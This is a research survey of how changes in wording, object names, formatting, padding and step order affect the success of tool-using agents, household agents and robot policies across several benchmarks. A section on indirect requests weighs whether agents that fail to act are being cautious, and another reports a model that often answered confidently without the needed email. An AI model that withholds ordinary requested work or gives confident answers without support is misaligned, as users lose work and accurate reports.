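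The experiment shows how a rewording that keeps the meaning could make an agent fail. If "I still need this function written" activated the same suppressing features as "discuss", the model would answer with text even though the user wanted a file. Gong and colleagues provide part of the evidence. They wrote requests without a command verb, such as questions beginning "Is it true that" and statements beginning "I haven't gotten to". For 160 of these requests that had led to a tool call, subtracting μ stopped 93.1% of the calls. The same internal state therefore affects tool calls for both explicit and implicit requests.

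But all 160 of those requests had produced a call, so they don't show that indirect wording weakens the state. Gong and colleagues also caution that explicit and implicit requests may produce the state in different ways. Researchers could test for weakening by giving the model pairs of equivalent requests, one direct and one indirect, and measuring whether the indirect version moves the layer-24 activation away from a tool call.

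The findings hold up fairly well outside the original prompts. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in six other open models with up to 24 billion parameters. In long customer-service conversations, subtracting the Qwen3-8B vector stopped 36.7% of the model's tool calls, and adding it produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. But the experiments examine only whether the first token opens a call, so they could help explain the WorkBench runs in which the agent never started, but not those in which it stopped halfway. Agents that reason before acting may also decide whether to call a tool in a different way.

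### When a remark may not be a request

An agent can reasonably take an indirect remark as something other than an instruction. A person who tells an email assistant "my inbox is a mess" may want it to delete messages, suggest a filing system or do nothing. Leaving the inbox alone is arguably sensible, so a test that counts this as a failure measures the agent's caution as well as its understanding.

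People often want only an answer. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports that users ask to understand existing code or behaviour in 18.2% of messages and ask for new code in 12.1%. An agent that treated every question as an order would change files that the user only wanted explained.

How sure the agent should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the probability that the user wants the action, W the cost of an unwanted action and M the cost of failing to act. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − q)W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of qM. Acting is better if

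q > W / (W + M)

If wrongly deleting an email is nine times as bad as failing to delete it, the agent should delete it only if it is more than 90% sure the user wants that. Looking up an email does almost no harm, so the agent should do it even when quite unsure. The agent should ask a follow-up question when asking is less bad than risking either mistake.

By this standard, caution could justify some of the WorkBench runs in which the agent used tools but made no change. It is a weaker justification for the runs with no tool call, since the agent could have looked for the email without risk. Those runs might still be defensible if the agent asked a useful question, but tool-call counts don't show whether it did. Chen and colleagues argue that reporting omissions and wrong actions separately can distinguish an appropriately cautious agent from one that quietly does less. That seems too optimistic,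 because both agents might omit the same calls and differ only in what they told the user.

The objection is strongest for the indirect WorkBench requests. Most of the 26 that failed validation no longer made clear which record to change. If all 26 were included in the results, they account for 78 of the 270 runs, more than enough to explain a net loss of 29. On ToolTalk, 83% of the indirect messages passed the check on meaning, so faulty rewordings are a smaller but not negligible problem there. Nearly all formal requests passed on both benchmarks, so the objection applies to them only where the polite phrasing turned orders into enquiries.

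Developers can also change how readily an agent acts. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude may only offer suggestions if a user asks "can you suggest some changes", even when the user wanted it to make the changes. The guide offers one system prompt that tells the model to make changes by default and infer what the user most likely wants, and another that tells it not to change anything without a clear instruction. OpenAI suggests a system prompt for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that tells the model to continue through implementation and testing once the user gives a direction. In its account of the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

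Researchers could test this objection by repeating the email study with each of Anthropic's two prompts. If telling the agent to act by default removed most of the loss from indirect and formal wording without adding many wrong actions, the agent had probably understood the requests but been too reluctant to act. If the loss remained, misunderstanding would be a more likely cause. Researchers could also show the reworded requests to people who haven't seen the originals and ask whether they would act, ask a question or do nothing. An agent's failure to act would then count as an error only on requests where nearly everyone said they would act.

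## Different names for the same object

An agent may recognise that it should act and still fail because the user and the environment have different names for the same object. In simulated households, small models often leave the right object where it is, even when they can look up its label and can match the user's word to that label if asked directly.

### Household tasks with renamed objects

Kim and colleagues built their household test, ALFWorld-Para, on ALFWorld, a text-only environment. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, such as a dining table with a book, a mug and a laptop on it, and chooses from a list of possible actions, with 50 steps to finish the task. It learns what is in the house only by visiting places and opening things, so it doesn't know in advance which labels the environment uses.

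The original instructions come from 12 templates, such as "put a [item] in [place]". Kim and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 226 instructions, changing the action in nine ways and the object names in two, either by adding a word ("hardcover book" for "book") or by using a synonym ("novel"). Including the 18 combinations of an action change with an object change, there are 29 types of paraphrase and 6,554 paraphrased instructions.

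The tests covered general-purpose models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. Success rates were 21% to 52% lower, in relative terms, on the reworded tasks. GiGPO-7B, a 7-billion-parameter agent, had the highest success rate on the original tasks, at 95.8%, but completed 61.8% of the reworded ones.

Synonyms for objects did most of the harm. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld-Para, averaged over the different ways of phrasing the action.

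| Agent | Object names unchanged | Word added | Synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO-7B (fine-tuned) | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% |
| StraTA-7B (fine-tuned) | 89.6% | 85.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (not fine-tuned) | 46.4% | 36.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3-24B (not fine-tuned) | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% |

GiGPO-7B's overall success rate was 62%. It would have been about 88% if the model had done as well with synonyms as with the original names. Most ways of rephrasing the action made little difference, except for questions and hints.

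Faulty paraphrases can't explain a drop this large. Three people checked 328 of the rewordings, and Kim and colleagues reviewed their disagreements and judged that 319 preserved the task. The other nine all involved a replaced word, such as "love apple" for tomato or "cackleberry" for egg. About a third of the instructions contain an object synonym, so the error rate among those may be around 8%.

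### Matching a synonym but not taking the object

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning on a few templates made the models forget what the synonyms mean. To test this, Kim and colleagues asked every model to match each of the benchmark's 111 replacement names to one of ALFWorld's 82 labels. Random guessing would be right 1.2% of the time.

The 7-billion-parameter models chose correctly nearly 80% of the time, and fine-tuning hardly changed this. Most of the names they always got wrong were obscure, such as "range eye" for a stove burner. The fine-tuned models could therefore still match ordinary synonyms, but they typically completed fewer than 20% of the tasks that used those synonyms.

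Kim and colleagues then measured how often agents took the target object when it was in view. This "taken rate" is the number of steps at which the agent takes the target, as a share of all steps at which the target is visible and not yet taken. The fine-tuned agents' taken rates were over 90% with the original names but only 20% to 56% with synonyms. Some of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter agents did worse than the same model before fine-tuning, which had a rate of 41.3%.

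The taken rate counts steps, so an agent that ignores the book once and takes it on the next step scores 50%, even though the delay may do no harm. But the rate also leaves out the destination, which the benchmark renames too. An agent asked to put a novel in the end table has to connect "novel" with the book and "end table" with the sidetable, and the taken rate measures only the first. This may partly explain why success was even lower than the taken rate.

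The pattern also appeared in ScienceWorld-Para, a second benchmark with simulated science tasks. Four fine-tuned agents averaged 50.9 out of 100 on the original instructions and 29.9 when synonyms replaced the object names. Rephrasing the action barely changed the score. The models matched about 70% of the synonyms correctly both before and after fine-tuning.

### How fixed templates could teach this behaviour

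During training in ALFWorld, the instruction always uses the same word for an object as the environment's label. If the agent has to find a book and sees nothing labelled "book", it should therefore look elsewhere. Reinforcement learning rewards this rule because it always works in training. But when a user asks for a "novel", the same rule makes the agent walk past an object labelled "book".

Kim and colleagues argue that the agent's incomplete view of the house makes the problem harder. A model with the full list of labels can pick "book" as the best match for "novel", but an agent in the middle of a task can't rule out that an unopened drawer contains something labelled "novel".

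One of their experiments supports this. At every step, they asked the model which of the objects seen so far the user meant, with "none" as an allowed answer, and then put its answer into the instruction. With synonyms, this raised GiGPO-7B's success rate from 12.1% to only 23.9%, although the model could match most synonyms when it had the full list. StraTA-7B's rate rose more, from 15.0% to 41.9%.

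Training on templates does not fully explain the drop, though. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that GiGPO-7B started from, had a relative drop of 87% with synonyms without any ALFWorld training, about the same as GiGPO-7B's 86%. Fine-tuning greatly increased success with the usual names but added only about 6 percentage points with synonyms. It seems to have taught the model a skill that depends on matching words, rather than destroying an earlier ability to handle synonyms. Fine-tuning one copy of the model with fixed names and another with varied names would test this directly.

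### Replacing the user's word with the environment's

Kim and colleagues also developed a fix called BINDIntent, which edits the agent's instruction and leaves the agent unchanged. A parser first picks out the object phrases, such as "novel" and "end table". After every new observation, BINDIntent decides whether to replace each phrase with a label the agent has seen.

The program starts by finding the label closest to the user's phrase. It measures distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their word vectors, which draw on a database of relations between words. At first it accepts only exact matches. The maximum distance then grows by 0.04 per step for the fine-tuned agents, so the program begins to accept synonyms as the agent explores.

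The program next estimates the chance that nothing better remains unseen. It fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, to the distances of the acceptable labels. Under this curve, the chance that another object's distance exceeds z is exp(−(z/η)^β), where η and β set its scale and shape. Averaging over plausible values of η and β gives p, the chance that an unseen object would be a worse match than the current best one. If k places remain unexplored, the chance that none contains a better match is

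P = p^k

For example, if p is 0.95, P is about 0.60 with ten drawers unopened and about 0.90 with two. When fewer than three labels are acceptable, the program uses a simpler estimate based on the number of labels seen and places left.

Finally, the program replaces the phrase at random, with the chance at each step set so that the probability of having replaced it by then equals the highest P so far. If P rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and the program hasn't yet replaced the phrase, it does so with probability (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.75. After the replacement, the agent reads "put a book in the sidetable" instead of "put a novel in the end table".

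The results for GiGPO-7B show why the program waits.

| Method | Object names unchanged | Synonym | All paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 89.2% | 12.1% | 61.8% |
| Use the closest label immediately | 62.5% | 41.9% | 54.1% |
| Ask the model at every step | 86.7% | 23.9% | 65.3% |
| BINDIntent | 88.9% | 57.6% | 77.4% |

Using the closest label immediately does a lot of harm when the user's word was already correct, because the program may replace that word before the agent reaches the object. BINDIntent mostly avoids this. Across the eight fine-tuned agents, it raised success with synonyms by 17.5 to 49.1 percentage points and overall success by 7.0 to 20.6 points. It takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step and needs no extra calls to the model.

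GiGPO-7B still did 31 points worse with synonyms than with unchanged names. The gains in ScienceWorld-Para were smaller, at 7.0 to 10.2 points on the 100-point scale. When names were unchanged, BINDIntent lowered the success rate of general-purpose models with at least 14 billion parameters by 2.8 to 4.2 percentage points. It also does not help an agent that fails to recognise a question or hint as an order.

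BINDIntent's success doesn't prove that Kim and colleagues are right about the cause, because restoring the word used in training should help no matter why the agent has trouble with synonyms.

The method would also be risky for a support agent, because "plan" may be closer to "insurance plan" than to "subscription". The agent can usually ask the customer what they mean instead.

### Robots that follow instructions

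Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. It has four suites of ten tasks, and each task has a single instruction used in both training and testing.

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paraphrased the instructions of the Goal suite in 43 ways, giving 4,092 new instructions. All ten Goal tasks start from the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. With the new instructions, success rates fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points across seven model configurations. Success rates were 19.8 to 51.0 points lower when the instruction used a different name for an object, such as "range" for "stove", than when it kept the original name.

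Kim, Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because there are few things a robot can do with each object. If the robot identifies the stove, it can probably guess that it should turn the stove on. Object names vary much more, and the training data often contain only one name for each object.

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran the same paraphrases on six publicly released models. They also used the reworded instructions from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another extension of LIBERO.

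| Model | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Para | LIBERO-Plus rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 82.2% | 91.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 75.7% | 89.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 74.3% | 83.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 71.3% | 86.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 70.5% | 89.1% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 51.2% | 67.0% |

All six models do about equally well on the original tasks, but their success rates on LIBERO-Para range from 51% to 82%. The range is 51% to 74% for GR00T-N1.7, π0.5 and FastWAM, the only models Wang and colleagues consider suitable for strict comparison. Their evaluations of the other three didn't fully meet their standard for reproducing the official setup.

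The two tests of wording also rank models' robustness differently. Cosmos Policy is second on the LIBERO-Plus rewordings but fifth on LIBERO-Para. This may be partly because LIBERO-Plus includes tasks in which a model can infer the goal from the scene, whereas LIBERO-Para does not.

### Where the robot loses the instruction

Kim, Kim and colleagues compared the robot's path in each failed attempt with the average path of successful attempts. In 80% to 96% of failures, the path was far from that average, so the robot was not just performing the right movement badly. They conclude that the models misidentify the task.

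Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that the model retains information about the right task, but the part that produces movements misuses it. They gave VLA-Adapter, a small model, a paraphrase and then the original instructions for all ten Goal tasks, with the same camera image each time. In 67.5% of cases, its movements for the paraphrase were closest to its movements for the right task's original instruction, compared with 10% expected by chance. For π0.5, the figure was 94.1%.

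They then ran VLA-Adapter on the paraphrase but replaced its language component's output with the output from a run on the original instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%. This shows that a repair can work at that point in the model, but not that the paraphrase had produced a usable signal, because the copied output came from the original wording.

Another of their experiments is better evidence. They used eight tasks to estimate 32 directions in which paraphrasing shifts the language component's output, then removed those directions from the output on the other two tasks. Success rose from 55% to 90%, though in only 20 attempts. Removing directions adds no information about which task is right, so the output for the paraphrased instruction must already have contained it. As in the household experiments, the model has information that it doesn't use when acting.

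Yin and Zhang also retrained the part of each model that produces movements so that it used the output of a separate text model. This raised VLA-Adapter's success rate on LIBERO-Para from 46.8% to 70.9% without any paraphrases in training. π0.5, which already did well, gained only 2 percentage points.

### Apparent robustness from ignoring the instruction

A robot that ignores its instruction would have a perfect prompt robustness ratio, since no rewording could change its behaviour. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found models that come close to ignoring their instructions. When the researchers replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx" or random letters, the robot made almost the same movements. It even reached for the bottle's usual position after they had removed the bottle. They call this stability "illusory robustness".

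Fei and colleagues got similar results by leaving the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, did about as well on the Object suite without an instruction as with one. But when they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero.

Li and colleagues measured how much a robot's success depends on the instruction by giving the robot the instruction for a different task and checking whether it still completed the original one. The language share is the robot's success rate with the right instruction minus its success rate with the wrong one, divided by its success rate with the right one.

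OpenVLA-OFT had a language share of only 2% on the Object suite but 100% on Goal. Goal was also the only suite where paraphrasing clearly lowered its success rate, by 10.4 percentage points. OpenVLA, which OpenVLA-OFT is based on, had a share of at least 97% on every suite and lost 15.6 to 38.0 points. A small loss on Object is therefore weak evidence of how well a model understands different wordings. But a high share doesn't always mean a large loss, since π0.5 had a share of 100% on Goal and lost only 7.2 points.

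These paraphrases kept every object's name, which may be why OpenVLA-OFT lost far less on Goal than the 33.2 points it lost on LIBERO-Para. But on the Spatial suite, OpenVLA lost 14.8 points when individual words changed and 48.0 when the sentence structure changed, so object names are not the only weakness.

### Combining several paraphrases

Language models often answer more accurately if they produce several answers and choose the most common one. Li and colleagues tried a similar method, which they call paraphrase consensus, on robots. At each decision, the robot model proposes a movement for each of several wordings of the instruction, and the robot makes the movement closest to all the others.

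It didn't help. The table shows OpenVLA's results on the Spatial suite, with 250 attempts for each method.

| How the robot chooses its movements | Success |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 85.6% |
| One paraphrase throughout | 47.6% |
| Consensus of the original and three paraphrases | 68.8% |
| Consensus of three paraphrases | 53.2% |
| Paraphrase with the highest model confidence at each decision | 57.6% |
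| Consensus of four random samples for one paraphrase | 58.0% |

In practice a robot would have only the user's wording, so the consensus of three paraphrases is the realistic case, but it was not clearly better than using one paraphrase.

To explain this, Li and colleagues write the movement proposed for wording k as a* + b_k + ε_k. Here a* is a correct movement, b_k is the consistent error caused by that wording, and ε_k is random error. If the robot executed the average of K proposals, its expected squared error would be

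‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖²

Using more proposals reduces random error. It reduces consistent error only if the errors from different wordings cancel out, and the results suggest that they mostly don't. Taking four samples for the same paraphrase raised success by 10.4 percentage points, so random error does matter, but success was still 27.6 points lower than with the original instruction.

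### Training on varied wording

Li and colleagues had more success when they trained OpenVLA for another 2,000 steps on its existing Spatial demonstrations, replacing the ten fixed instructions with 210 paraphrases. A control model got the same extra training with the original instructions.

| Model | Original instructions | Paraphrases used in training | New paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
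| Extra training, original instructions | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Extra training, paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The control shows that the improvement came from the varied wording, not just from more training. A second pair of training runs gave nearly the same result. The model also hadn't learned to ignore its instructions, since its language share stayed at 97%. On the Goal suite, training with varied wording reduced the loss caused by paraphrasing from 36.8 percentage points to 4.0, while the control lost 43.6 points.

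Training on a wider range of tasks doesn't have the same effect. In LIBERO-Para, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on four times as many tasks lost 32.4 points, almost the same as the 33.2 lost by the version trained only on Goal.

But it is unclear whether training on paraphrases would solve the problem of synonyms. Li and colleagues kept the objects' names in their paraphrases and tested the model only on tasks it had already learned. A household agent trained this way might handle many ways of saying "put the book in the sidetable" and still walk past the book when someone asks for a novel. Researchers could test this by training an agent with several names for each object, then giving it instructions with names that never appeared in training.

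## Order, format and harmless detail

In most agent tests, changing a request's order, layout or length while keeping its important nouns and verbs lowers success rates less than wording the request indirectly or renaming an object. The main exception is when a simple search program uses the user's whole message as its query, because irrelevant remarks can then cause the search to miss the document the agent needs.

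### Lowercase letters, dates and polite phrases

On GAIA, the environment test by Rabanser and colleagues turns "What is the population of Paris in 2024-01-15?" into "Please what is the population of paris in January 15, 2024? Thank you." The test can also change the spacing, the number format and the order of bullet points, or make the instruction more formal or terse. It has three strengths, and the published results come from the middle one. Only the strongest adds irrelevant context to the question and clutter to the tool outputs.

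These changes did little harm. In Princeton's latest table, all 15 agents kept at least 91% of their original success rate, and eight scored 1.00. No agent lost more than about 3 percentage points, while the median loss from the naturalistic rewordings was about 9 points. Fourteen agents scored higher on this test than on the rewordings, and the fifteenth scored 1.00 on both.

The naturalistic rewordings also use lowercase letters and casual punctuation, so those features probably don't explain the damage. Abbreviations, fragments and accidental changes of meaning are more likely causes.

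In an earlier Princeton table of 12 agents, all six with an accuracy above 35% scored at least 0.93, but four of the six weaker ones scored between 0.67 and 0.78. In the latest table, the seven agents below 35% accuracy score between 0.91 and 1.00. Princeton repaired the GAIA harness between the two versions, so the earlier low scores may have come from the harness rather than the weaker models.

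The test also changes the format of what tools return, so it does not isolate the effect of the question's format. A score near 1 suggests that neither change matters much, unless one helps as much as the other hurts. A low score can't show which change caused it.

On τ-bench, the test changes only the format of the tool data and leaves the customer's request as it is. For example, "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" and the field "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber". Princeton University reports an average score of 0.82 across the two benchmarks for one agent. Since every agent scored at least 0.91 on GAIA, this one must have scored about 0.74 or less on τ-bench. The format of tool data may therefore affect some agents more than the format of a question does, although 26 tasks are too few to be sure.

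### Markdown, JSON and plain text

Developers often write instructions for agents in Markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols such as # and *. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared Markdown with plain text by giving five models between 10 and 160 instructions at once and counting how many they followed. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, the difference was less than 3 percentage points. Gemini Flash did 5.1 points better with Markdown at 80 instructions but 1.7 points worse at 120. Only Qwen 35B showed a steady trend of notable size, and it favoured plain text. At 160 instructions, Qwen 35B did 4.8 points better with plain text, which means it followed about eight more instructions.

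That experiment measured how well models follow instructions, not whether agents finish tasks. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) examined files that tell agents what to do in software projects on GitHub. It found pictographic symbols, such as check marks, in 47.4% of the files, including one file with 171. It found no earlier work that isolates the effect of these symbols on whether agents complete tasks or misread instructions.

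The largest effects of notation on agent tasks appear in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested two base models on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the stricter of two measures, MiMo-V2.5-Base scored 14.67 with JSON, a notation built from braces and quoted labels. It scored 30.67 with Markdown and 42.00 with Markdown plus XML tags, which mark where each part begins and ends.

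The researchers suggest that the tags help a model separate its actions from their results. A base model has to infer this structure, so it probably depends on the layout more than a model trained as an assistant does. The experiment also changed the notation of the whole exchange between the model and the harness, not just the task request.

Other studies change the notation of tools but not the user's words. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) replaced JSON with two more compact notations on four agent benchmarks. TOON uses indentation and table-like rows instead of most brackets and quotation marks, while TRON defines a repeated structure once and reuses it. Kutschka and Geiger tested five configurations of open models with 17 to 32 billion active parameters.

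When only the tool descriptions and results used the new notation, TOON lowered average accuracy by up to 9 percentage points. TRON's effect ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 14. The same notation could help a model on one benchmark and hurt it on another. With TOON, Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% to 53% on one set of function calls but gained 13 points on a different benchmark.

The models did even worse when they also had to write their tool calls in the new notation. Most almost never succeeded on tasks that required several calls at once. In longer tasks, the harness could not read some calls, and the model's retries sometimes used more text than the compact notation had saved. Kutschka and Geiger attribute the failures to the models' much greater experience with JSON. Reasoning before acting helped Qwen3-32B read TOON as accurately as JSON, but did not help it write TOON.

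Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, tested whether models choose tools better without JSON. In their method, the model lists every available tool and writes YES or NO beside each one. They compared this with ordinary JSON tool calls on 32 customer-service and mental-health messages, using ten models. They then had another model rewrite the system prompts and tool descriptions, but kept the user messages the same.

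| System prompt and tool descriptions | JSON tool calls | YES or NO for each tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 89.6% |
| Rewritten | 69.9% | 85.3% |

Rewriting the developer's text changed average accuracy by 1.5 points with JSON and 4.3 with the new method, much less than switching methods did. But the gain from switching may not come from the notation, because the new method makes the model consider the tools one by one, which would probably help in any format. The test also had only one turn, and none of its tools took arguments.

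*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found a similar complication when it compared JSON calls with short programs that call the tools. Across 14 models, programs were no more accurate than JSON when a task needed only a short chain of calls, but were 18.8 percentage points more accurate on chains of at least 12. The researchers attribute this to the number of turns, because a model using JSON has to respond again after every call, while a program can run the whole chain.

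### How extra words hide the right document

Chen and colleagues tested harmless detail by burying each request in the middle of a long ramble, for example about an overflowing inbox or the need for coffee, that added no facts about the task. When the task was to answer questions about an email archive, a search program used the whole message as its query and passed five emails to the model. How much accuracy fell depended heavily on the search program.

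| Search program | Right email among the five, original wording | gpt-5.6-terra | gpt-5.4-mini | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 92.8% | −26.0 | −25.0 | −27.1 |
| BGE-M3 | 88.8% | −4.5 | −5.0 | −3.3 |
| SPLADE | 93.5% | −3.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The last three columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points. BM25 and SPLADE found the right email about equally often with the original questions, so a test with one wording would have missed most of the difference between them.

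BM25 is a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. In its usual form, the score of document D for query Q is

score(Q, D) = Σ_{q in Q} IDF(q) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b|D|/L))

Here f is the number of times the word q appears in the document, |D| is the document's length, L is the average document length, and k₁ and b are constants. IDF(q) is the word's weight, which is higher for rarer words. A common version is ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where n of the N documents contain the word. The fraction equals 1 for a word that appears once in a document of average length.

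Suppose someone with 273 emails, the median in the study, asks when the Calgary lease ends. If 5 emails contain "Calgary" and 10 contain "lease", the weights of these words are 3.89 and 3.22. An email of average length that contains each word once scores 7.11, ignoring the other words in the question.

The person might also say that they have just left a meeting, need coffee and have a desk covered in paper. If 5 emails contain "coffee", 8 contain "desk" and 60 contain "meeting", the words' weights are 3.89, 3.44 and 1.26. An email inviting a colleague to stop by someone's desk for coffee after a meeting then scores 8.59, above the email about the lease. The lease email's score has not fallen, but if five others outscore it, it won't be passed to the model.

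More padding gives irrelevant emails more words to match. Chen and colleagues looked at the questions for which BM25 had found the right email using the original wording. BM25 still found the right email 95.7% of the time in the quarter with the least padding, where messages grew to between 1.6 and 2.4 times their original length, but only 44.6% of the time in the quarter with the most, where messages were at least 3.6 times as long.

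SPLADE also gives words weights, but a trained language model sets them, so it can learn to give "coffee" little weight in an aside, whereas BM25 weights the word only by its rarity. With SPLADE, padding hardly changed how often the right email reached the model, so most of the remaining 3-point loss for gpt-5.6-terra must have arisen when the model read the question and the emails. The rewrites both lengthened the message and moved the question to the middle, so the experiment can't show which change made the question harder to answer.

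A failed search can easily go unnoticed. Across the original and restyled questions, gpt-5.6-terra using SPLADE answered 237 times without the right email. It gave a confident answer in 176 of these cases and reported that the information was missing in only 55.

Rambling requests had no significant effect on the two agent benchmarks, possibly because agents that write their own search queries can leave out the padding. Success changed by −4.7 percentage points on ToolTalk (95% interval −13.3 to +4.0) and −1.9 on WorkBench (−7.0 to +3.3). A moderate loss is still possible, especially on ToolTalk.

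Shortening requests can also reduce success. Concise rewrites lowered success on ToolTalk by 9.0 points (p = 0.010), while on WorkBench success rose by 4.1 points, which was not significant. The ToolTalk result was the only significant one among 12 comparisons involving the plain control styles. If none of those styles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about 11%. The harm from shortening is therefore plausible but needs replication.

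Irrelevant text can also come from outside the user's request. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added random documents or old chat messages to the context on several benchmarks, including τ-bench. With random documents, the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, dropped by 64.2%. This average is a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence, so a collapse on one benchmark can account for much of such a drop. For example, scores of 60 and 10 have an ordinary average of 35 but a harmonic mean of about 17.

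In a test, noise also led a tool-using agent to call search tools repeatedly and collect more irrelevant text. A user's idle remark is usually much shorter than a document, so these results probably overstate the risk it poses.

### When order matters

Some requests can't be reordered without changing the task. "Download my invoices, then cancel my subscription" may be impossible in reverse, because cancelling could close the account that holds the invoices. The order of two steps doesn't affect the result if, from every starting state, both orders leave the environment in the same final state. Cancelling a subscription and changing a postal address would normally meet this condition.

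The order of the words can also carry meaning even when the order of the steps doesn't matter. A customer may list seats from most to least preferred, and swapping the days in "Friday, no, Saturday" changes which day the customer wants. But "Email me the confirmation once you have cancelled my subscription" makes clear that the cancellation comes first, even though it mentions the email first.

A user may ask for a particular order even when another order would lead to the same end state. *ESI* (2026) tested this with a robot agent that arranges digits to form the largest number. The scene and the goal stayed the same, but each of three instructions asked for the digits to be placed in a different order. An end-state check would pass a robot that ignored the requested order, so the researchers also checked videos of the runs. Their agent followed all three orders and completed the task each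 time, while a baseline agent completed it under two. Each agent had only three runs, so the experiment shows how to test for order more than it shows a difference between the agents.

Most of the evidence on harmless changes of order comes from models that write a single response. *Order Matters* (2025) gives a model a task, such as writing a story, followed by constraints on features such as length and format, and then changes the order of the constraints. According to later work, this research found effects of up to 25%.

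*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that a constraint's position in a list had almost no effect on whether the model satisfied it. The study shuffled lists of 2 to 12 constraints and measured the correlation between position and success. The correlation averaged 0.029 in absolute value, and its direction changed with the length of the list. Position explained less than 0.1% of the variation.

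Both findings may be right. A correlation with position shows whether models generally favour the start or the end of a list, but it can miss the effect of particular arrangements. For example, a model might follow a length limit more often when the limit comes straight after a formatting rule. Random shuffling would average out such effects.

The available tests of agents, including ReliabilityBench and the GAIA test, combine reordering with other changes. RealSWE also regrouped the sentences of its requests, which had little effect on average success. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cleaner method that rearranges only the facts in a reasoning problem that don't depend on each other. Researchers could apply this method to tool-using agents, running each order several times.

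The order of the tool descriptions, which the user never sees, can also matter. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) normally lists a computer-use agent's tools alphabetically. Shuffling the list hardly changed results on tasks where the tools were useful, but changed results considerably where they were not. The researchers suggest that when no tool fits the task, the order of the descriptions may lead the model to try a different approach.

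## Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Whether stronger models are less sensitive to wording depends partly on how researchers measure sensitivity. On GAIA, more accurate agents tend to keep a larger share of their successes after rewording, but they also tend to lose more percentage points of accuracy. Both trends are weak enough to be due to chance, and other benchmarks show no consistent pattern.

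### Newer, larger and reasoning models

Rabanser and colleagues report that the latest frontier models are generally a little more robust to rewording than earlier ones. They also find that robustness generally improves with model size, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, are generally more reliable.

The finding on size concerns overall robustness, which averages separate ratios for tool faults, environment changes and rewording. This average can rise for reasons unrelated to wording. On GAIA, it is 0.78 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for GPT-5.5, but about three-quarters of that gap comes from GPT-5.5 handling tool faults better.

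Comparing successive models from one company shows the effect of rewording alone more clearly. The table uses the latest GAIA and τ-bench results, including those on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. The last two columns show the approximate loss in percentage points.

| Earlier and newer model | Benchmark | Ratio, earlier | Ratio, newer | Points lost, earlier | Points lost, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
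| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 0.69 | 0.88 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 0.83 | 0.92 | 10 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 0.82 | 0.86 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 0.79 | 0.84 | 15 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 0.73 | 0.91 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 0.87 | 1.00 | 8 | 0 |

The newer model has the higher ratio in all six rows. If there were no real change and the rows were independent, this would happen about one time in 64. Individually, only the GAIA gains of the Flash models and GPT-5.5 are clearly larger than normal run-to-run variation. The τ-bench ratios come from 26 tasks and have standard errors of up to about 0.08.

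Some of the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 in the table may come from more reasoning rather than from the newer model. Rabanser and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.2, one of them labelled "medium" for its reasoning effort, and the figures above are for the other. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 is no more reliable overall on GAIA than its predecessor, but GPT-5.5 scores 0.79 and the version of GPT-5.2 in the table scores 0.72. Princeton therefore probably compared GPT-5.5 with the medium version.

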